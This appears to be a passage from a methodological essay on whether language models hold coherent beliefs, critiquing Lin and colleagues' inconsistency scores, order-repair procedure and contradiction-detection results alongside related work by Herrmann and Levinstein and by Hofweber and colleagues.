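Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat coherence as one of four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model is like a belief. The other three are accuracy on matters where we expect the model to be right, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the representation helps determine what the model writes. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

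Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of coherence include pairs such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A model should represent both as true or both as false, because they describe the same situation. A two-way contradiction breaks this rule. However, they apply the standard to internal representations, and they doubt that researchers can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. An inconsistency score uses only answers, so it is at best indirect evidence about coherence. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that behaviour can reveal more than this, at least in capable models.

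Herrmann and Levinstein argue that coherence alone is also too weak a standard, because many things besides belief are coherent. A model might represent which sentences most Westerners believe, or which ones would be true in some imaginary world. The alphabetical program is another example of coherence without belief. Accuracy alone is not enough either. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy, but the accuracy fell to 40–60% when the sentences contained "not". The probes had picked up something that merely coincided with truth in the original examples.

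*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures whether models lie, relies more heavily on consistency. It treats a model as holding a belief when its answers to several related questions agree, and larger models passed these checks more often. This criterion is reasonable for a test of lying, which must establish what a model believes before comparing that with what the model asserts. But agreement between related answers doesn't establish that a model's beliefs about many different pairs would fit into one order.

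Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are language models rational?* whether we should demand coherence of a model at all. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because people ought to be coherent, but a toaster is arational because no such standard applies to it.

On one view, a belief is a state that is faulty if it is false. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. The states of a model trained only to predict text have the purpose of predicting text, so a false picture of the world is not a fault if it predicts the text better. The training text also contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces it well may have to be incoherent. Further training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new purpose, and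 then they may count as beliefs that ought to be coherent.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue against inferring what a system represents from its training goal. They point out that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in many matters because doing so is useful. A model could likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. The disagreement is over whether a belief must have truth as its purpose, or whether a state that tracks the truth and guides behaviour is enough.

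All the models in Lin and colleagues' main test had training beyond text prediction, so on either view it is reasonable to expect some coherence from them. But Hofweber and colleagues warn that an inconsistent answer may not show a failure of rationality. If books give different birth dates for Wace, a model may contradict itself because it learned its training text well. To tell whether a contradiction comes from the training text or from a failure of rationality, researchers would have to train a model on text whose consistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues report that in their first experiments of this kind, the model's probabilities reflected how incoherent the text was.

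They also define a degree of belief for language models. Ask whether a statement p is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, as(p), and of disagreeing, ds(p), and calculate

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If a model ought to be coherent, these degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. For example, if ties are impossible, its degrees of belief in "Anna was born before Boris" and "Boris was born before Anna" should add up to 1.

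A model can meet this standard and still have a high inconsistency score. For example, a model with no information about twenty people can coherently assign even odds to every pair. If its forced answers then varied like coin flips, it would score about 82%.

Coherent uncertainty can produce a circular triad even if the model always chooses the more probable answer. Suppose it considers three birth years equally likely for each person:

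- Anna: 1103, 1105 or 1107
- Boris: 1101, 1106 or 1108
- Clara: 1102, 1104 or 1109

Anna was born before Boris in five of the nine combinations of their dates, Boris before Clara in five of nine, and Clara before Anna in five of nine. The more probable answers therefore form a cycle, although the probabilities behind them are coherent. But no order of birth makes more than two of the three answers true, so coherent probabilities for them can't add up to more than 2. If a model gives each of the three answers more than a two-thirds chance, its degrees of belief are incoherent.

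It is debatable whether answers with a probability of only five in nine express beliefs. In the related preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book but also believes that she must have made a mistake somewhere, because she is fallible. Philosophers usually conclude that beliefs can be individually rational but inconsistent together. Lai argues in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox* (2025) that no rational beliefs are actually inconsistent in that case. Recording a language model's degrees of belief would avoid part of this dispute by distinguishing a cycle of confident answers from a cycle of near-guesses.

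### What the repaired order adds

Lin and colleagues turn a model's contradictory answers into a single order by reversing the arrows that don't fit. They describe the result as a "consistency-preserving abstraction of the model's beliefs". Their maps place each state by its rank in these orders on the two axes. They judge that the maps of five models capture reality well and that four are close to random.

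The description suits some models much better than others. GPT-4o's score of 0.9% on the east-west order of the states means that the repaired order contradicts fewer than one in 200 of its answers. For Llama-3-8B, which scored 88.2%, the repaired order contradicts about 44% of its answers. A model that answered at random would do about as badly, and the procedure would still turn its answers into a complete map, which can make it look as if the model had a strange but definite idea of the country.

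Repair also settles questions that the answers leave open. A circular triad can be repaired into three equally good orders, and the program has to choose one even though the model's answers give no reason to prefer it. The repaired order has no ties and no measure of uncertainty, so it ranks two artworks from the same year in the same way as two released nine years apart.

A better test of whether the order describes the model's beliefs would be to construct it from a random half of the answers and count how many of the other half it predicts. If the model guesses, the order should predict only about 50% of them. Rewording the questions would make the test harder. Lin and colleagues report no such test for the models' answers.

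A further experiment used true facts to bring the repaired graph of the states closer to reality. The procedure sorts the states and uses the true order to correct the arrows that point backward. It then adds whatever follows by transitivity. Next, it finds the state furthest from its true position, adds a true fact about that state, and starts again. It stops when no reversed arrows remain.

| Model and axis | Facts supplied | Deduced by transitivity | Kept from the model |
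|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, east-west | 14 | 3 | 1,258 |
| GPT-4o, north-south | 22 | 8 | 1,244 |
| o1-mini, east-west | 27 | 8 | 1,240 |
| o1-mini, north-south | 40 | 47 | 1,188 |
| DeepSeek-V3, east-west | 6 | 1 | 1,268 |
| DeepSeek-V3, north-south | 11 | 6 | 1,255 |

Fourteen facts were enough to complete the procedure for GPT-4o's 1,275 east-west pairs. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that a few facts might align a model with reality. But the procedure uses the full true order to choose those facts, because without it no one could tell which state was furthest out of place. It therefore needs far more knowledge than the fourteen facts.

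The stopping rule is a more serious problem because it checks for consistency instead of truth. If a model reversed the whole map, its answers would all be wrong but consistent with each other. There would be no reversed arrows, so the procedure would stop at once without supplying any facts. Lin and colleagues note that the number of facts needed is close to the number of reversed arrows at the start. That number therefore measures how often the model contradicted itself. The figures don't show how many of the 1,258 answers kept from GPT-4o are true.

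Only 17 of the 1,275 relations in GPT-4o's repaired east-west order came from outside its own answers, so the order is still mostly the model's. For o1-mini's north-south order, the number is 87. The procedure changes only the graph, so GPT-4o could give the same contradictory answers if someone asked it the same questions again.

### Noticing contradictory premises

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models detect contradictions in text they are given. They used the invented map with a chain of steps, but made the steps contradict each other. For each of the 380 questions, the model could state how two points were related or answer "INCONSISTENT". The next table compares the share of contradictions detected with two of the inconsistency scores from the main tests. For the consistent chain of steps, it uses the east-west score.

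| Model | Contradictions noticed | Score on chain of steps | Score on artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.9% | 0% | 14.7% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% | 6.3% | 21.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% | 26.7% | 3.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.3% | 55.1% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% | 81.3% | 8.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.1% | 79.8% | 55.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.8% | 73.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 72.7% | 4.2% |
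| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 12.4% | 83.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.5% | 76.2% | 23.9% |

The four models that noticed the most contradictions are also the four with the lowest scores on the consistent chain, in the same order. This makes sense if noticing the contradiction requires the same long addition. Nineteen steps are enough to connect twenty points, but the researchers supplied twenty steps, so the last one presumably closed a loop. To find the contradiction, a model would have to add up every step and see that the total wasn't zero. But it can answer a question about two neighbouring points from one step, so it has little reason to check the rest.

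Lin and colleagues report no results for consistent premises with the same instructions. A model that answered "INCONSISTENT" to everything would score 100%, so the high scores would be more informative if we knew how often those models also gave that answer for consistent premises. The 380 questions may also cover the pairs on a single contradictory map, in which case they test one example many times.

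Detecting a contradiction in a prompt is a different ability from avoiding contradictions between answers. GPT-4o missed 85% of the contradictions in the prompt but rarely contradicted itself about the artworks. o4-mini detected nearly all of the contradictions in the prompt but contradicted itself about the artworks more often than GPT-4o did. In the detection task, the prompt contains all the conflicting statements. When a model answers a question about the artworks, the prompt doesn't include its other answers, so even a perfect ability to detect contradictions wouldn't help it avoid them.

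Lewis noticed his mistake only when he considered the street and the railway together. Researchers could similarly show a model three of its own answers that form a cycle and ask whether they can all be true. If the model corrected one, they could ask the original questions again in new conversations. The contradiction would probably return, because the correction would not be in the prompt and the model's parameters would not have changed.
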